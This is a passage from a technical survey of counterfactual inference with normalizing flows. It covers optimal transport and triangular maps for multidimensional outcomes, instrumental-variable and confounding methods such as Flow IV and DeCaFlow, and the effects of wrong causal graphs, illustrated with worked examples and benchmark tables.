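In a larger benchmark with 108 configurations, it found the right direction about 97% of the time when mechanisms switched. Its error was 0.16 for abrupt switches and 0.10 for gradual ones, compared with 0.73 and 0.59 for the monotone model. Since the likelihood contains no information about the direction, these results depend on how well the simulated switches match the model's other assumptions.

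### Pushing a box and opening a door

Tan and colleagues then used MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where they could compute the true counterfactual by rerunning an episode with a different action. In the Push task, a robot moves a box towards a goal, and in the Door task, it opens a door. For each task, the models learned from 128 episodes and then answered 32 counterfactual questions. In half of these questions, the different action changed whether the robot succeeded.

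Direction switches were much more common in Door. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted success or failure. The repeated runs included only three of the models.

| Model | Door, main run | Door, average of three runs | Push, main run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalInverter | 100% | 96% | 56% |
| Transformer | 100% | 55% | 66% |
| Conditional flow | 84% | 71% | 66% |
| Feed-forward network | 100% | – | 75% |
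| Linear model | 88% | – | 75% |

On Door, CausalInverter was the most reliable of the three models that were run more than once. Removing its ability to switch direction raised its mean squared error in the door's angle from 0.11 to 0.63. The conditional flow predicted the angle more accurately, with an average error of 0.05 over three runs against CausalInverter's 0.11, but it more often put the door on the wrong side of the success threshold. On Push, no model in the table beat the 75% accuracy of always predicting failure, since only 8 of the 32 counterfactual episodes succeeded.

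These simulations are a weak test of the theory. For both tasks, Tan and colleagues replaced the flows in CausalInverter with penalised linear regressions on hand-designed features, and the Door version had only 190 parameters. The conditional flow skipped abduction by setting its noise to zero when it made predictions, instead of recovering the noise from the observed episode. Its scores therefore do not show how accurate a monotone flow's counterfactuals would have been.

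## Outcomes with more than one dimension

The percentile formula works only when the outcome is a single number, and many outcomes are not. The HIV trial recorded two cell counts for each patient, and an image has thousands of pixels. In one dimension, the output of a continuous invertible mechanism either always rises or always falls as the noise increases, so an analyst who knows the direction can work out the counterfactual. In two or more dimensions, invertibility still allows infinitely many counterfactuals.

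### Rotating the noise

Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman show this with a rotation. Let Y = f(U, T), where the noise U is a pair of independent standard normal numbers. Split the parent values into two groups, A and B, and define a second mechanism:

f′(u, t) = f(u, t) for t in A  
f′(u, t) = f(R(u), t) for t in B

Here R rotates the plane around the origin by some angle. The density of U depends only on the distance from the origin, so the rotation does not change U's distribution. The two mechanisms therefore imply the same distribution of outcomes for every value of T, in observational data and in experiments. But if a case has parents in A and the counterfactual sets them to values in B, the second mechanism rotates the case's noise before computing the outcome, so it gives a different answer from the first.

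The argument also covers noise with other continuous distributions, because an analyst can convert it to normal noise and treat the conversion as part of the mechanism. The only exception is a mechanism whose output stays the same under every rotation of u. Such a mechanism depends only on the distance of u from the origin, so a single noise dimension would be enough.

As an example, suppose a randomised trial measures an outcome with two components. Without treatment, the components are independent standard normals, a distribution written N(0, I). With treatment, each has variance 2 and their covariance is 1, which is N(0, Σ) with Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. One mechanism that fits both arms is

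Untreated: y₁ = u₁, y₂ = u₂  
Treated: y₁ = 1.37u₁ + 0.37u₂, y₂ = 0.37u₁ + 1.37u₂

An untreated patient with the outcome (1, 0) would have had the outcome (1.37, 0.37) with treatment. If the treated mechanism first rotates the noise by 90°, the treated outcome is (0.37, 1.37) instead, and a rotation by 180° gives (−1.37, −0.37). All three versions of the mechanism fit both arms perfectly.

Requiring the mechanism to change smoothly with its parents does not solve the problem. When the outcome is a single number, an invertible mechanism cannot reverse direction as a continuous parent, such as a dose, changes unless the mechanism jumps. With two components, however, the angle of rotation can grow gradually with the dose, and every patient's outcome still changes smoothly.

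Rotations preserve the distance from the origin, so in this example they can only move the counterfactual around an ellipse, but other relabellings can move it anywhere. Braun and colleagues prove that if an outcome has at least two dimensions and a smooth density that is positive everywhere, every point in the space is a possible counterfactual for every case, unless the analyst has covariates that carry information about the noise. Similarly, stirring a liquid leaves its density the same everywhere but can move any drop to any place.

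### Triangular maps and optimal transport

Two common methods restore a unique answer by restricting the mechanism to a class that contains only one map from a given noise distribution to a given outcome distribution.

One is the class of triangular monotone maps, which autoregressive flows implement. Here they process the components of a single outcome in a fixed order, and the unique triangular map between two distributions is called the Knothe–Rosenblatt map. For an outcome with two components, it extends the percentile formula:

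y₁′ = F₁⁻¹( F₁(y₁ | t) | t′ )  
y₂′ = F₂⁻¹( F₂(y₂ | y₁, t) | y₁′, t′ )

The first component keeps its percentile, and the second keeps its percentile among cases with the same first component. In the example, a first component of 1 is at the 84th percentile of untreated outcomes, and the 84th percentile of treated outcomes is 1.41. The second component, 0, is at the median. Among treated patients with a first component of 1.41, the median of the second is 0.71, so the counterfactual is (1.41, 0.71). If we reverse the order, the second component stays at its median of 0. Among treated patients with a second component of 0, the 84th percentile of the first is 1.22, so the counterfactual is (1.22, 0).

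The *optimal transport map* is the map T that carries the noise distribution to the outcome distribution with the smallest average squared movement, E‖T(u) − u‖². A theorem by the mathematician Yann Brenier states that exactly one such map exists if both distributions have finite variance and the noise has a density. It is also the only map between them that is the gradient of a convex function. This property generalises the idea of a rising function, because for any two noise values u and w it implies

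(T(u) − T(w)) · (u − w) ≥ 0

Under an optimal transport map, the directions in which the noise and the outcome move are never more than 90° apart. Between normal distributions with mean zero, the map multiplies the noise by a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. When the noise distribution is N(0, I), the treated mechanism in the example is this map, so optimal transport gives (1.37, 0.37).

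| Map to the treated outcomes | Counterfactual for (1, 0) | Average squared movement |
|---|---|---|
| Triangular, first component first | (1.41, 0.71) | 0.72 |
| Triangular, second component first | (1.22, 0) | 0.72 |
| Optimal transport | (1.37, 0.37) | 0.54 |
| Optimal transport after a 90° rotation | (0.37, 1.37) | 6.00 |

Rotating the noise by 15° in one direction and then applying the optimal transport map gives exactly the same answers as one of the triangular maps, and rotating it by 15° in the other direction gives the answers of the other. The data therefore fit every row of the table equally well.

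The two classes involve different causal assumptions. Using a triangular map means assuming that the second noise term never affects the first component. This makes sense if the first component is a cause of the second and they have no hidden common cause, in which case the outcome is really two variables, each with its own mechanism. This assumption is harder to justify for two cell counts that both reflect a patient's immune health, or for the pixels of an image, where any order is arbitrary. Some orders also give smoother or simpler maps, which are easier to estimate, as *Transport for Conditional Sampling* notes.

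Optimal transport does not require an order for the outcome's components. It assumes that the noise acts on the outcome without rotation, and it measures movement by squared distance, which adds up the squared changes in each component. Adding them is reasonable for the coordinates of an object in space, but it is unclear how large a change in blood count should equal a given change in blood pressure.

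These weights connect the classes. *Transport for Conditional Sampling* describes how optimal transport turns into a triangular map as the weight on movement in the later components shrinks relative to the weight on movement in the earlier ones. In the example, giving the second component a quarter of the weight changes the answer from (1.37, 0.37) to (1.41, 0.58). As its weight approaches zero, the answer approaches (1.41, 0.71).

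### Optimal transport with continuous flows

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues use optimal transport to extend the one-dimensional identifiability theorem to vector outcomes such as images. Their model is a continuous flow like that of Le and colleagues, except that all components of the outcome move together, so it needs no order:

dx/dt = v(x, t; pa)

Here the network v gives the velocity, and x starts as the noise at t = 0 and ends as the outcome at t = 1.

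Many velocity fields carry the same noise distribution to the same outcomes. *Dynamic optimal transport* selects the one with the lowest average squared speed:

minimise ∫₀¹ E‖v(x, t; pa)‖² dt

Jean-David Benamou and Yann Brenier showed that following this field from start to finish gives the ordinary optimal transport map. Each point moves in a straight line at constant speed.

In *flow matching*, the usual training method, the network learns average velocities along straight lines between randomly paired noise values and outcomes, as in the model of Le and colleagues. The averaging bends the paths, so the final map is invertible but generally not the optimal transport map.

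De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues therefore pair the noise values and outcomes in each batch to minimize the total squared distance between them, then train the network on the lines between the pairs. This pairing approximates optimal transport better as the batches grow, but images and other high-dimensional outcomes require very large batches.

The pairing can introduce a serious error if a batch mixes different parent values. Suppose a treatment raises every component of the outcome. In a batch with both treated and untreated patients, the optimal pairing tends to assign high noise values to treated patients and low ones to untreated patients. The noise then depends on the treatment, violating the assumption that they are independent. To avoid this, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues compute a separate pairing for each value of the parents, grouping continuous parents such as age into narrow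 bins.

Their uniqueness theorem requires several conditions:

- There are no hidden common causes, so the noise is independent of the parents.
- The noise has as many dimensions as the outcome and a fixed distribution, which they take to be uniform on a unit cube.
- The noise and the outcome each have a density between two positive constants on a bounded convex region. This excludes outcomes that form separate clusters with empty space between them.
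- The velocity field is smooth enough that only one path passes through each point.

Under these conditions, there is exactly one optimal transport map for each value of the parents, and it is invertible. A perfectly fitted model of this kind therefore gives only one counterfactual. As in one dimension, that counterfactual is correct only if the real mechanism belongs to the assumed class.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues describe the resulting counterfactual map as rank-preserving, but such a map can still reverse the order of two patients on a single component. Suppose the untreated outcome is (u₁, 0.1u₂) and the treated outcome is (u₁ + 0.9u₂, 0.9u₁ + u₂). Both are optimal transport maps. Without treatment, patient A has the outcome (0, 0) and patient B has (0.5, −0.2). With treatment, A would stay at (0, 0) and B would have (−1.3, −1.55), so B's first component would go from higher than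 A's to lower.

In this example, the map between observed and counterfactual outcomes also violates the inequality for monotone maps given earlier, contrary to the theorem as stated. The proof uses a weighted dot product, and the ordinary dot product needs a further condition, according to an appendix. Uniqueness does not depend on this point.

### When a hidden cause affects the treatment

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues also consider three standard settings in which a hidden variable affects both the treatment and the outcome. In the *backdoor* setting, measured covariates account for all dependence between the treatment and the noise. In the *front-door* setting, the treatment affects the outcome only through a measured intermediate variable, which the hidden variable does not directly affect. In the *instrumental variable* setting, a variable that is independent of the noise changes the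 treatment and affects the outcome only through the treatment.

In the backdoor setting, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues had already shown that invertibility can be enough, even for vector outcomes, provided the noise distribution varies sufficiently with the covariates. At each covariate value, the noise density and its gradient together form a vector. For an outcome with d components, there must be d + 1 covariate values whose vectors are linearly independent at every noise value. A relabelling of the noise then has to preserve many different distributions at once. For example, a rotation around the origin preserves a normal distribution centred there, but not one centred elsewhere.

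De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues prove a similar result for the front-door setting. The treatment itself takes the place of the covariates there, because the hidden cause makes the noise distribution differ between treatment values. Confounding therefore provides information that is missing when the treatment is random. For an outcome with two components, the condition requires three treatment values, so a yes-or-no treatment is not enough.

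For instrumental variables, variation alone is not enough, and the earlier theorem covered only monotone mechanisms whose outcome is a single number. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues extend the theorem to vector outcomes by assuming that the mechanisms are optimal transport maps. They argue for this extension only briefly and do not rework the steps of the original proof, so it has weaker support than the front-door result.

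### Ellipses with a known answer

To test the method, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues adapted a simulation by Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues. Each case is a point on an ellipse. The noise consists of two numbers, U₀ and U₁, that set the lengths of the ellipse's axes, and the parent is an angle a that determines where on the ellipse the point lies:

x₀ = U₀ · (2 + sin a)  
x₁ = U₁ · (2 + cos a)

Given one point and its angle, the model has to predict where the point would be at every other angle, which traces the whole ellipse. The angle is random in the first version, while in the front-door version a hidden variable affects both the angle and the axes.

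The table shows the average percentage error in the counterfactual points. The columns give the number of times the solver evaluates the network as it follows a path.

| Setting and model | 2 evaluations | 10 evaluations | 50 evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random angle, ordinary flow matching | 33.6% | 9.2% | 2.3% |
| Random angle, optimal transport pairing | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Front-door, ordinary flow matching | 19.9% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
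| Front-door, optimal transport pairing | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

The large gaps in the first column arise mostly because a solver can follow a nearly straight path in two steps but not a curved one. With 50 evaluations, the ordinary flow also does well in both settings, although theory guarantees its answer only in the front-door setting. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues had tested a spline flow with random angles and found an error of 607%, so switching to continuous flows coincided with a much larger improvement than adding optimal transport.

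De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues then broke the assumptions one at a time by changing the model:

| Change to the optimal transport flow | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| Ordinary flow matching, so the map need not be monotone | 2.3% |
| Random disturbances during abduction | 3.1% |
| Random disturbances during prediction | 3.1% |
| Guidance, from the weakest to the strongest setting | 2.2% to 9.8% |
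| One pairing for all angles, so the noise depends on the angle | 47.0% |

Guidance, which image generators use to exaggerate the influence of their inputs, makes abduction and prediction inconsistent with each other. The mistake in the last row is by far the most damaging, and a common check would not have revealed it. When the researchers changed the angle and then changed it back, this model still returned close to the original point because its map remained invertible.

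In these tests, a model violates assumptions that the simulated world satisfies. The true mechanism stayed the same, so the results do not show how the optimal transport flow performs when its assumptions about the world are false. A further test used a noise distribution with several peaks, which is harder to learn. The error rose to 2.0% for the optimal transport flow and 7.7% for the ordinary flow.

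The ellipses are also a favourable case. At any angle, the true mechanism only multiplies each axis length by a number between 1 and 3. It is therefore both a triangular map, in either order of the axes, and an optimal transport map from the distribution of the axis lengths. A perfectly fitted triangular flow would give the right answers too, so the experiment cannot show which class is the better assumption. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues also applied their method to chest X-rays, for which the true counterfactuals are unknown.

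### The choice of noise distribution

In practice, nobody knows the true noise distribution. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues assume uniform noise in their theorem and say this loses no generality, since an invertible map connects any two continuous noise distributions. Braun and colleagues reply that the theorem guarantees a unique answer only for a fixed noise distribution. With another distribution, optimal transport can give a different counterfactual for the same case and data.

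The two-component example shows the effect. Suppose the noise terms are still independent normals, but their standard deviations change:

| Standard deviations of u₁ and u₂ | Optimal transport | Triangular, first component first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (1.33, 0.24) | (1.41, 0.71) |
| 1 and 1 | (1.37, 0.37) | (1.41, 0.71) |
| 2 and 1 | (1.39, 0.49) | (1.41, 0.71) |
| 4 and 1 | (1.41, 0.58) | (1.41, 0.71) |

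Braun and colleagues attribute the difference to what happens when two maps are applied in sequence. Let f and h be mechanisms of the same class that both fit the data perfectly, f with one noise distribution and h with another. Let g be the map of this class from the first noise distribution to the second.

If g and h are triangular maps, applying g and then h gives another triangular map. For each value of the parents, this combined map carries the first noise distribution to the correct outcome distribution. Only one triangular map does this, so f(u; pa) = h(g(u); pa). Since g does not depend on the parents, it cancels when abduction and prediction are combined, and f and h give the same counterfactual.

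The argument fails for optimal transport because applying two such maps in sequence does not generally give a third. For normal distributions, the sequence corresponds to a product of symmetric matrices, which is usually not symmetric. For example, doubling u₁ and then applying the treated mechanism from the example gives

y₁ = 2.73u₁ + 0.37u₂  
y₂ = 0.73u₁ + 1.37u₂

The coefficients 0.37 and 0.73 would have to be equal in an optimal transport map. The mechanism f therefore differs from g followed by h, and the change of noise does not cancel. This problem does not occur in one dimension, because the optimal transport map is the increasing map, and applying one increasing function after another gives an increasing function.

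The same argument explains a result from the ellipse experiments. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues tried a flow whose velocity field has no rotation at any moment. Without the special pairing, its error was 2.3%, the same as for an ordinary flow. Many small steps without rotation can still add up to a map with some rotation.

Units of measurement matter for a similar reason. If a laboratory switches to a unit four times as large for the second component, that component's values shrink to a quarter. An analyst who keeps standard normal noise then gets (1.41, 0.58) after converting back, instead of (1.37, 0.37). Triangular answers do not change, because percentiles are the same in any unit, but they do depend on the order of the components, which has no effect on optimal transport.

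Transporting outcomes directly from one treatment to another avoids having to choose a noise distribution. Braun and colleagues attribute this approach to De Lara and co-authors. With three or more treatments, however, the resulting counterfactuals can contradict each other. Transporting a patient's outcome from drug A to drug B and then to drug C may give a different result from transporting it directly from A to C. A shared noise distribution prevents this, but the choice of distribution then becomes one of the model's causal assumptions.

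How much these choices matter depends on the data. If a treatment shifts the whole outcome distribution without changing its shape, every map discussed here except the rotated ones predicts the same shift for everyone. In the HIV trial, Braun and colleagues compared triangular maps in both orders with optimal transport from standard normal noise. All three predicted that adding didanosine would raise the CD4 cell count of almost every patient and leave the CD8 count nearly unchanged. The median distance between the triangular and optimal transport predictions was 0.15 standard deviations. The predictions differed most for patients with high CD4 and low CD8 counts, for whom one triangular map predicted a fall in CD8 and optimal transport predicted a rise, but the trial had few such patients.

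The agreement between the three maps is reassuring if we already accept that the treatment does not rotate or reflect the noise much. All three maps share that assumption, so their agreement is not evidence for it. Reflecting the noise of the treated patients would fit the outcomes in both arms just as well but give very different counterfactuals.

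## Hidden common causes and wrong causal graphs

The percentile formula compares cases that received different treatments, so it requires those groups to have the same noise distribution. This assumption often fails because people choose treatments for reasons that also affect the outcome.

Suppose that doctors give higher doses of a drug to sicker patients, and that nobody records how sick each patient was. Let A be the dose and Y a later symptom score, both measured relative to their averages:

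A = I + H  
Y = −A + U, where U = 4H + E

Here H is the hidden severity, I is how freely the patient's doctor prescribes, and E covers everything else that affects symptoms. All three are independent standard normal variables. Each extra unit of the drug lowers every patient's score by 1.

In the records, however, higher doses go with worse symptoms. Patients with dose A have an average severity of A/2, so their noise U averages 2A. Their scores are therefore normal with mean A and standard deviation 3. A flow trained on doses and scores learns

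Y = A + 3u, with u standard normal

and fits the data perfectly. Take a patient with a dose of 2 and a score of 5. The true noise is 7, so the score without the extra dose, at A = 0, would have been 7. The flow recovers u = (5 − 2)/3 = 1 and predicts a score of 3. It implies that the drug made this patient worse, although it helped.

The patient is at the 84th percentile of an unusually sick group, whose noise averages 4. The flow moves the patient to the 84th percentile of a healthier group, whose noise averages 0. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) explains that, in general, an unmeasured variable that affects several others makes their noise terms dependent. But the noise that the flow recovers is independent of the dose, so comparing the two does not reveal the hidden common cause. The flow's estimate of the average effect is also wrong, which does not happen when only monotonicity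 fails.

### Instrumental variables

If the hospital assigns patients to doctors at random, the doctor's prescribing habit I is an instrument, because it is independent of the patient's noise and affects symptoms only through the dose. The fitted flow violates this independence. Its recovered noise is (2H − 2I + E)/3, which is lower on average for patients whose doctors prescribe higher doses. Among linear models Y = bA + noise, only b = −1 makes the noise independent of I.

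Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove a version of this for nonlinear mechanisms Y = f(A, U) whose outcome is a single number. The treatment and the instrument each take n values, and the theorem has five conditions:

1. The instrument is independent of the noise, I ⊥ U, and affects Y only through A.
2. The mechanism f(a, ·) increases strictly with the noise for every a, or decreases strictly for every a. It and its inverse are twice differentiable.
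3. The joint distribution P(i, a, y) is differentiable in y.
4. *Positivity*: p(u, a) > 0 for all u and a, so cases with any noise value can receive any treatment.
5. *Variability*: |det M(u)| ≥ c > 0 for every u, where M(u) is the n × n matrix with P(A = aⱼ | U = u, I = iₖ) in row k and column j.

With two treatments and two instrument values, the determinant in the last condition is

P(a₁ | u, i₁) − P(a₁ | u, i₂)

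Suppose the instrument is a letter inviting people to a training course. The letter must change the probability of attending by at least c at every noise value. If the people with the highest noise values always attend, with or without a letter, the condition fails. More treatments require an instrument with more values. An analyst cannot check the condition directly, because it involves the unobserved noise.

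The proof compares two models that fit the data, after converting the noise in each to its percentile. Let s(z; a) translate percentiles from one model to the other at treatment a. Without confounding, the slope of s must be 1 for every treatment. An instrument gives a weaker requirement, with one equation for each of its values i:

Σⱼ P(aⱼ | s(z; aⱼ), i) · s′(z; aⱼ) = 1

These are n equations for n slopes. At z = 0, positivity gives s = 0 for every treatment, so the probabilities in each equation add up to 1, and setting every slope to 1 solves every equation. Variability rules out any other solution. Repeating the argument in small steps from z = 0 to z = 1 shows that s leaves every percentile unchanged, so both models give the same counterfactuals.

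### Covariates that block the confounding

If the hospital had recorded severity, an analyst could compare patients who were equally sick. Among them, the dose depends only on the doctor. This is the backdoor setting, with severity as the covariate Z.

For an invertible mechanism whose outcome has d components, the backdoor theorem of Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues has three conditions:

1. The treatment is independent of the noise at each value of the covariates, U ⊥ A | Z.
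2. The Jacobian determinants of f and its inverse with respect to the noise are differentiable in the treatment.
3. For every u, there are d + 1 covariate values at which the vectors (p(u | z), ∇p(u | z)) are linearly independent.

When the outcome is a single number, the third condition means that the logarithms of two noise densities have different slopes at u. In the drug example, patients of severity h have normal noise with mean 4h and standard deviation 1. The slope at u is 4h − u, which differs between any two severities, so the condition holds. If severity changed only the spread of noise centred on 0, all the slopes would be 0 at u = 0 and the condition would fail. In that case, replacing u with −u would leave every noise distribution unchanged.

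The proof starts with two models that fit the data and a function g(u; a) that translates the noise of one into the noise of the other. The noise distribution at each covariate value z does not depend on the treatment a, so differentiating the change-of-variables formula with respect to a gives one linear equation per value of z for how g and its Jacobian determinant change with a. With d + 1 independent equations for d + 1 unknowns, all these changes must be zero. Then g is the same for every treatment and cancels out of the counterfactual.

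The proof differentiates with respect to the treatment, so it covers a continuous treatment such as a dose but not a yes-or-no treatment. When the mechanism is monotone and the outcome is a single number, it is simpler to apply the percentile formula among cases with the same covariates. This requires both treatments to occur among those cases.

### Building the independences into the network

Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues generate noise that has the required independences, then train the network to reproduce the data. One could instead train a flow and penalise any forbidden dependence in the noise it recovers. In the table, ε₁ and ε₂ are independent normal draws and û is the model's noise for the outcome.

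| Setting | Noise | Treatment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confounding | û from ε₂ | Taken from the data | f(a, û) |
| Instrument | û from ε₂ | Generated from i, û and ε₁ | f(a, û) |
| Covariates | û from z and ε₂ | Taken from the data | f(a, û) |

In the instrument design, û influences the treatment, which allows for confounding, but the instrument never influences û. In the covariate design, z can affect the outcome only by changing û, because f does not receive z as an input. Each step is a conditional flow, and the flows are trained together by maximum likelihood. After training, only f is needed for counterfactuals.

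The first test used the original version of the ellipse task, in which a covariate influenced both the angle and the lengths of the axes. The covariate design had an average error of 1%. An ordinary flow had an error of 6,607% when it received only the angle, and 6,582% when it also received the covariate.

Adding the confounder to a flow's inputs was therefore not enough. The outcome has two components, so the flow could still relabel the noise differently at each angle. Average errors of 66 times the true value suggest some extreme predictions, so the direction of the gap is more informative than its size. The successful network also violated some of the theorem's smoothness conditions, because its input layers had kinks.

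The second test simulated the video-streaming problem. The model predicts what the download speed would have been if the streaming algorithm had picked another quality, and the simulation provides the true answers. The table gives errors as percentages of the error of a standard simulator that assumes quality has no effect on speed. Each figure is a mean over ten training runs, with its standard deviation.

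| Training data | Method | Error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random quality choices | Flow without confounding | 4.1 ± 2.1% | 28 s |
| Trial of ten algorithms | Instrument | 10.0 ± 0.7% | 127 s |
| Trial of ten algorithms | CausalSim, an earlier method | 9.3 ± 1.0% | 1,091 s |
| Algorithms that look only at the buffer | Covariate | 10.4 ± 7.8% | 37 s |
| Trial of two such algorithms | Instrument and covariate | 6.4 ± 2.4% | 49 s |

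In the trials, the instrument is the randomly assigned algorithm. The covariate is the buffer, the amount of video already downloaded. Some algorithms choose the video quality from the buffer alone. Randomising the quality gave the lowest error, but it disrupts the service for viewers. The covariate method needed no trial, though its results varied a lot between runs. The comparison does not include a flow that ignores confounding in the same data, so it does not show how much the remedies helped.

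### Flow IV

The instrument theorem above requires a treatment with finitely many values and an outcome that is a single number. Braun, Peña and Daoud (2026), in *Flow IV*, extend the approach to continuous treatments and outcomes with several components. Write the treatment's mechanism as A = f_A(I, U_A), where U_A may depend on the outcome's noise U. Besides a valid instrument, they assume:

- *Triangular monotonicity*: each component of Y is strictly monotone in its own noise term and otherwise depends only on the treatment and earlier noise terms. The user knows the order.
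- *A strong instrument*: p(a | i) > 0 for every treatment a and instrument value i that can occur.

Suppose a model g fits the data, has the same triangular structure as the true mechanism f, and satisfies the required independences. Then, by their theorem, g(a, ũ) = f(a, ψ(ũ)), where ψ is invertible and does not depend on a. Because ψ is the same for every a, it cancels when we infer ũ from an observation and then change a, so g gives the true counterfactuals.

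The proof fixes the treatment noise. Only the instrument can then change the treatment, and the instrument is independent of the outcome's noise, so differences in treatment are as good as random. Since only one triangular map connects two noise distributions, the relabelling must be the same at every treatment level the instrument can produce for that value of the treatment noise.

This argument works only if the instrument can move a case with any treatment noise to every treatment level. The strong-instrument condition does not guarantee this, although Braun and colleagues derive it from that condition. Suppose that the treatment A equals U_A when the noise U_A is negative and exp(I) · U_A when it is positive, where I is the instrument and the noise is normal. Every treatment level can occur at every instrument value, so the condition holds. But the instrument does not affect the treatment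 when it is negative, so the data cannot separate the treatment's effect from confounding in those cases.

Conversely, one of their own simulations violates the stated condition but has the property the proof uses. It sets A = I + sin(U_A), so each instrument value allows only treatments within 1 of it. But the instrument is normally distributed, so it can still bring any case to any treatment level.

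Flow IV has one flow each for the instrument, treatment and outcome. A fourth flow turns independent normal draws into treatment and outcome noise terms that can depend on each other. All four train together by maximum likelihood. Braun and colleagues compared Flow IV with Deep IV, which assumes additive noise, and with a control-function method that they adapted using the same assumption. Flow IV was about as accurate as these methods, or more accurate, at almost every strength of confounding. Its advantage was largest when the outcome was the noise multiplied by a function of the treatment, Y = (sin(A + 1.5) + 1) · U. It also did better on a system whose mechanism was not invertible, where no method could recover every counterfactual.

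An image experiment used handwritten digits, with brightness changed so that higher digits were brighter on average. When used to change the brightness of a 4, a model that ignored this confounding also changed the digit, producing a 0 at the darkest setting and a 9 at the brightest. Flow IV kept the 4 and had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.015 for the other model, although it changed the brightness somewhat too little. This version of Flow IV did not enforce the triangular structure, so the theorem does not cover it. Enforcing the structure with a simple network made the images look unrealistic.

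Two further simulations tested the triangular assumption on outcomes with two components:

| True outcome mechanism | Model | Counterfactual error |
|---|---|---|
| Triangular | Flow IV, correct order | 0.18 |
| Triangular | Flow IV, reversed order | 0.39 |
| Triangular | Model that ignores confounding | 0.86 |
| Not triangular | Flow IV | 0.59 |
| Not triangular | Model that ignores confounding | 0.45 |

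Correcting for confounding can thus do more harm than good when the model has the wrong form. In the last system, the mechanism also changes orientation when the treatment's absolute value exceeds 0.9, which happens in about a fifth of cases. No increasing triangular flow can represent this change, so the missing triangular structure may not be the only reason for the error.

Braun and colleagues also reanalysed a study of Chinese aid to African regions, which used Chinese steel production as an instrument and night-time light as a measure of development. The original linear analysis found a small positive effect. With Flow IV, they could not conclude that the average effect differs from zero, though the linear estimates mostly lay within Flow IV's confidence band. The fitted curves suggested that aid might help brighter regions up to a point and harm darker ones. Nobody can check these regional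 counterfactuals, and they rely on the assumption that steel production affects the regions only through aid.

### Flows with hidden variables

Sometimes there is no instrument, but the data contain *proxies*, measured variables that carry information about the hidden cause. In the drug example, a nurse's rough rating of severity would be a proxy. *DeCaFlow* (Almodóvar, Javaloy and colleagues, 2025) combines a causal normalizing flow with a network that infers the hidden variables. It handles continuous variables, and the user supplies the causal graph, including which variables the hidden causes affect. One trained model can answer every causal question that is identifiable by Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for deriving effects from a graph. With proxies, it can also answer some questions that those rules alone cannot settle.

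Almodóvar and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a counterfactual is identifiable whenever the matching interventional question is. This result must depend on the restricted form of the model, because with arbitrary mechanisms even complete experimental data leave many counterfactuals undetermined. DeCaFlow was more accurate than existing methods on Ecoli70, a benchmark with three independent hidden causes, tens of observed variables and hundreds of causal questions. *Spatial Deconfounder* (2025) points out that DeCaFlow applies only to certain types of variable, such as continuous treatments.

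Another approach assumes that the hidden cause, such as an unrecorded disease subtype, has only a few possible values. *Controlling for discrete unmeasured confounding in nonlinear causal models* (2024) replaces the flow's Gaussian base distribution with a mixture of Gaussians, one for each value. The flow's layers pass information only from cause to effect. The method can detect and correct the confounding if the data are a piecewise affine transformation of such a mixture. This strong assumption about the shape of the data takes the place of an instrument or proxy.

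Despite their name, the "deconfounding flows" in *Debiased Counterfactual Generation via Flow Matching from Observations* (2026) adjust for measured confounders and assume there are no hidden ones.

### Varying the strength of confounding

Without an instrument, covariates or proxies, a user can still ask how strong the confounding would have to be to change the conclusion. *Sensitivity Analysis to Unobserved Confounding with Copula-based Normalizing Flows* (2025) describes a method for this, ρ-GNF, which expresses the noise terms of the treatment and the outcome as increasing functions of two standard normal variables with correlation ρ. The user fixes ρ, trains the flow by maximum likelihood and computes the average causal effect. Repeating this for many values of ρ gives a curve of the effect against ρ.

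The table applies the same idea to the drug example. Each row fits the recorded doses and scores perfectly. The last column is for the patient with a dose of 2 and a score of 5, and goes beyond the average effects that ρ-GNF reports.

| ρ | Effect of one more unit | Patient's score at dose 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | +1.4 | 2.1 |
| 0 | +1.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | +0.6 | 3.9 |
| 0.43 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.69 (true value) | −1.0 | 7.0 |
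| 0.8 | −1.8 | 8.7 |

The drug appears harmful if ρ is below 0.43 and helpful if it is above. We cannot tell from the data which is true, but a doctor who knows how strongly severity influences prescribing might be able to.

A single correlation cannot describe every kind of confounding. In two of the Flow IV simulations, the outcome's noise depends on the square of the treatment's noise, so it is high when the treatment's noise is either very low or very high. The two noises are then uncorrelated despite strong confounding, and no point on the ρ-GNF curve represents that situation.

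### Missing and reversed arrows

A missing arrow can turn a measured variable into a hidden common cause. Suppose the hospital did record severity, but the analyst draws no arrow from severity to symptoms. The flow for symptoms then receives only the dose and predicts 3 instead of 7 for the same patient, as before. The model also gives wrong answers to questions about severity. One more unit of severity raises the score by 3 in the true system (4 directly, minus 1 through the higher dose), but by only 1 in the model.

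This mistake is visible in the data, unlike a truly hidden cause. The recovered noise has a 0.67 correlation with severity. Adding the arrow would cut the spread of scores around their predicted mean from 3 to 1, which roughly triples the density the model assigns to the observed scores. Pawlowski and colleagues saw a similar gain when they restored the arrow from thickness to brightness in their digit images.

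A reversed arrow is harder to detect because a flow with the wrong order can fit the data perfectly, as in the earlier chain with x₂ = 2x₁ + u₂. That flow wrongly changes x₁ when the user sets x₂, and it doesn't update x₂ when the user sets x₁. For the case (x₁, x₂) = (1, 3), setting x₁ to 0 should lower x₂ to 1, but the reversed flow leaves x₂ at 3.

A wrong causal order has a subtler effect when both variables are downstream of the treatment. Suppose a drug affects blood pressure and heart rate, and the analyst is wrong about which one influences the other. With no hidden causes, either order gives the correct joint distribution under each dose, so average effects do not change. Individual counterfactuals can still change because the two orders correspond to different triangular maps. The reversed-order test in Flow IV isolates a related mistake, which roughly doubled the error.

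Few experiments measure the effect of wrong graphs this directly. Poinsot and colleagues recommend that simulations introduce complications, such as hidden confounders and wrong graphs, one at a time so that researchers can tell which of them makes a method fail.

### Feedback loops

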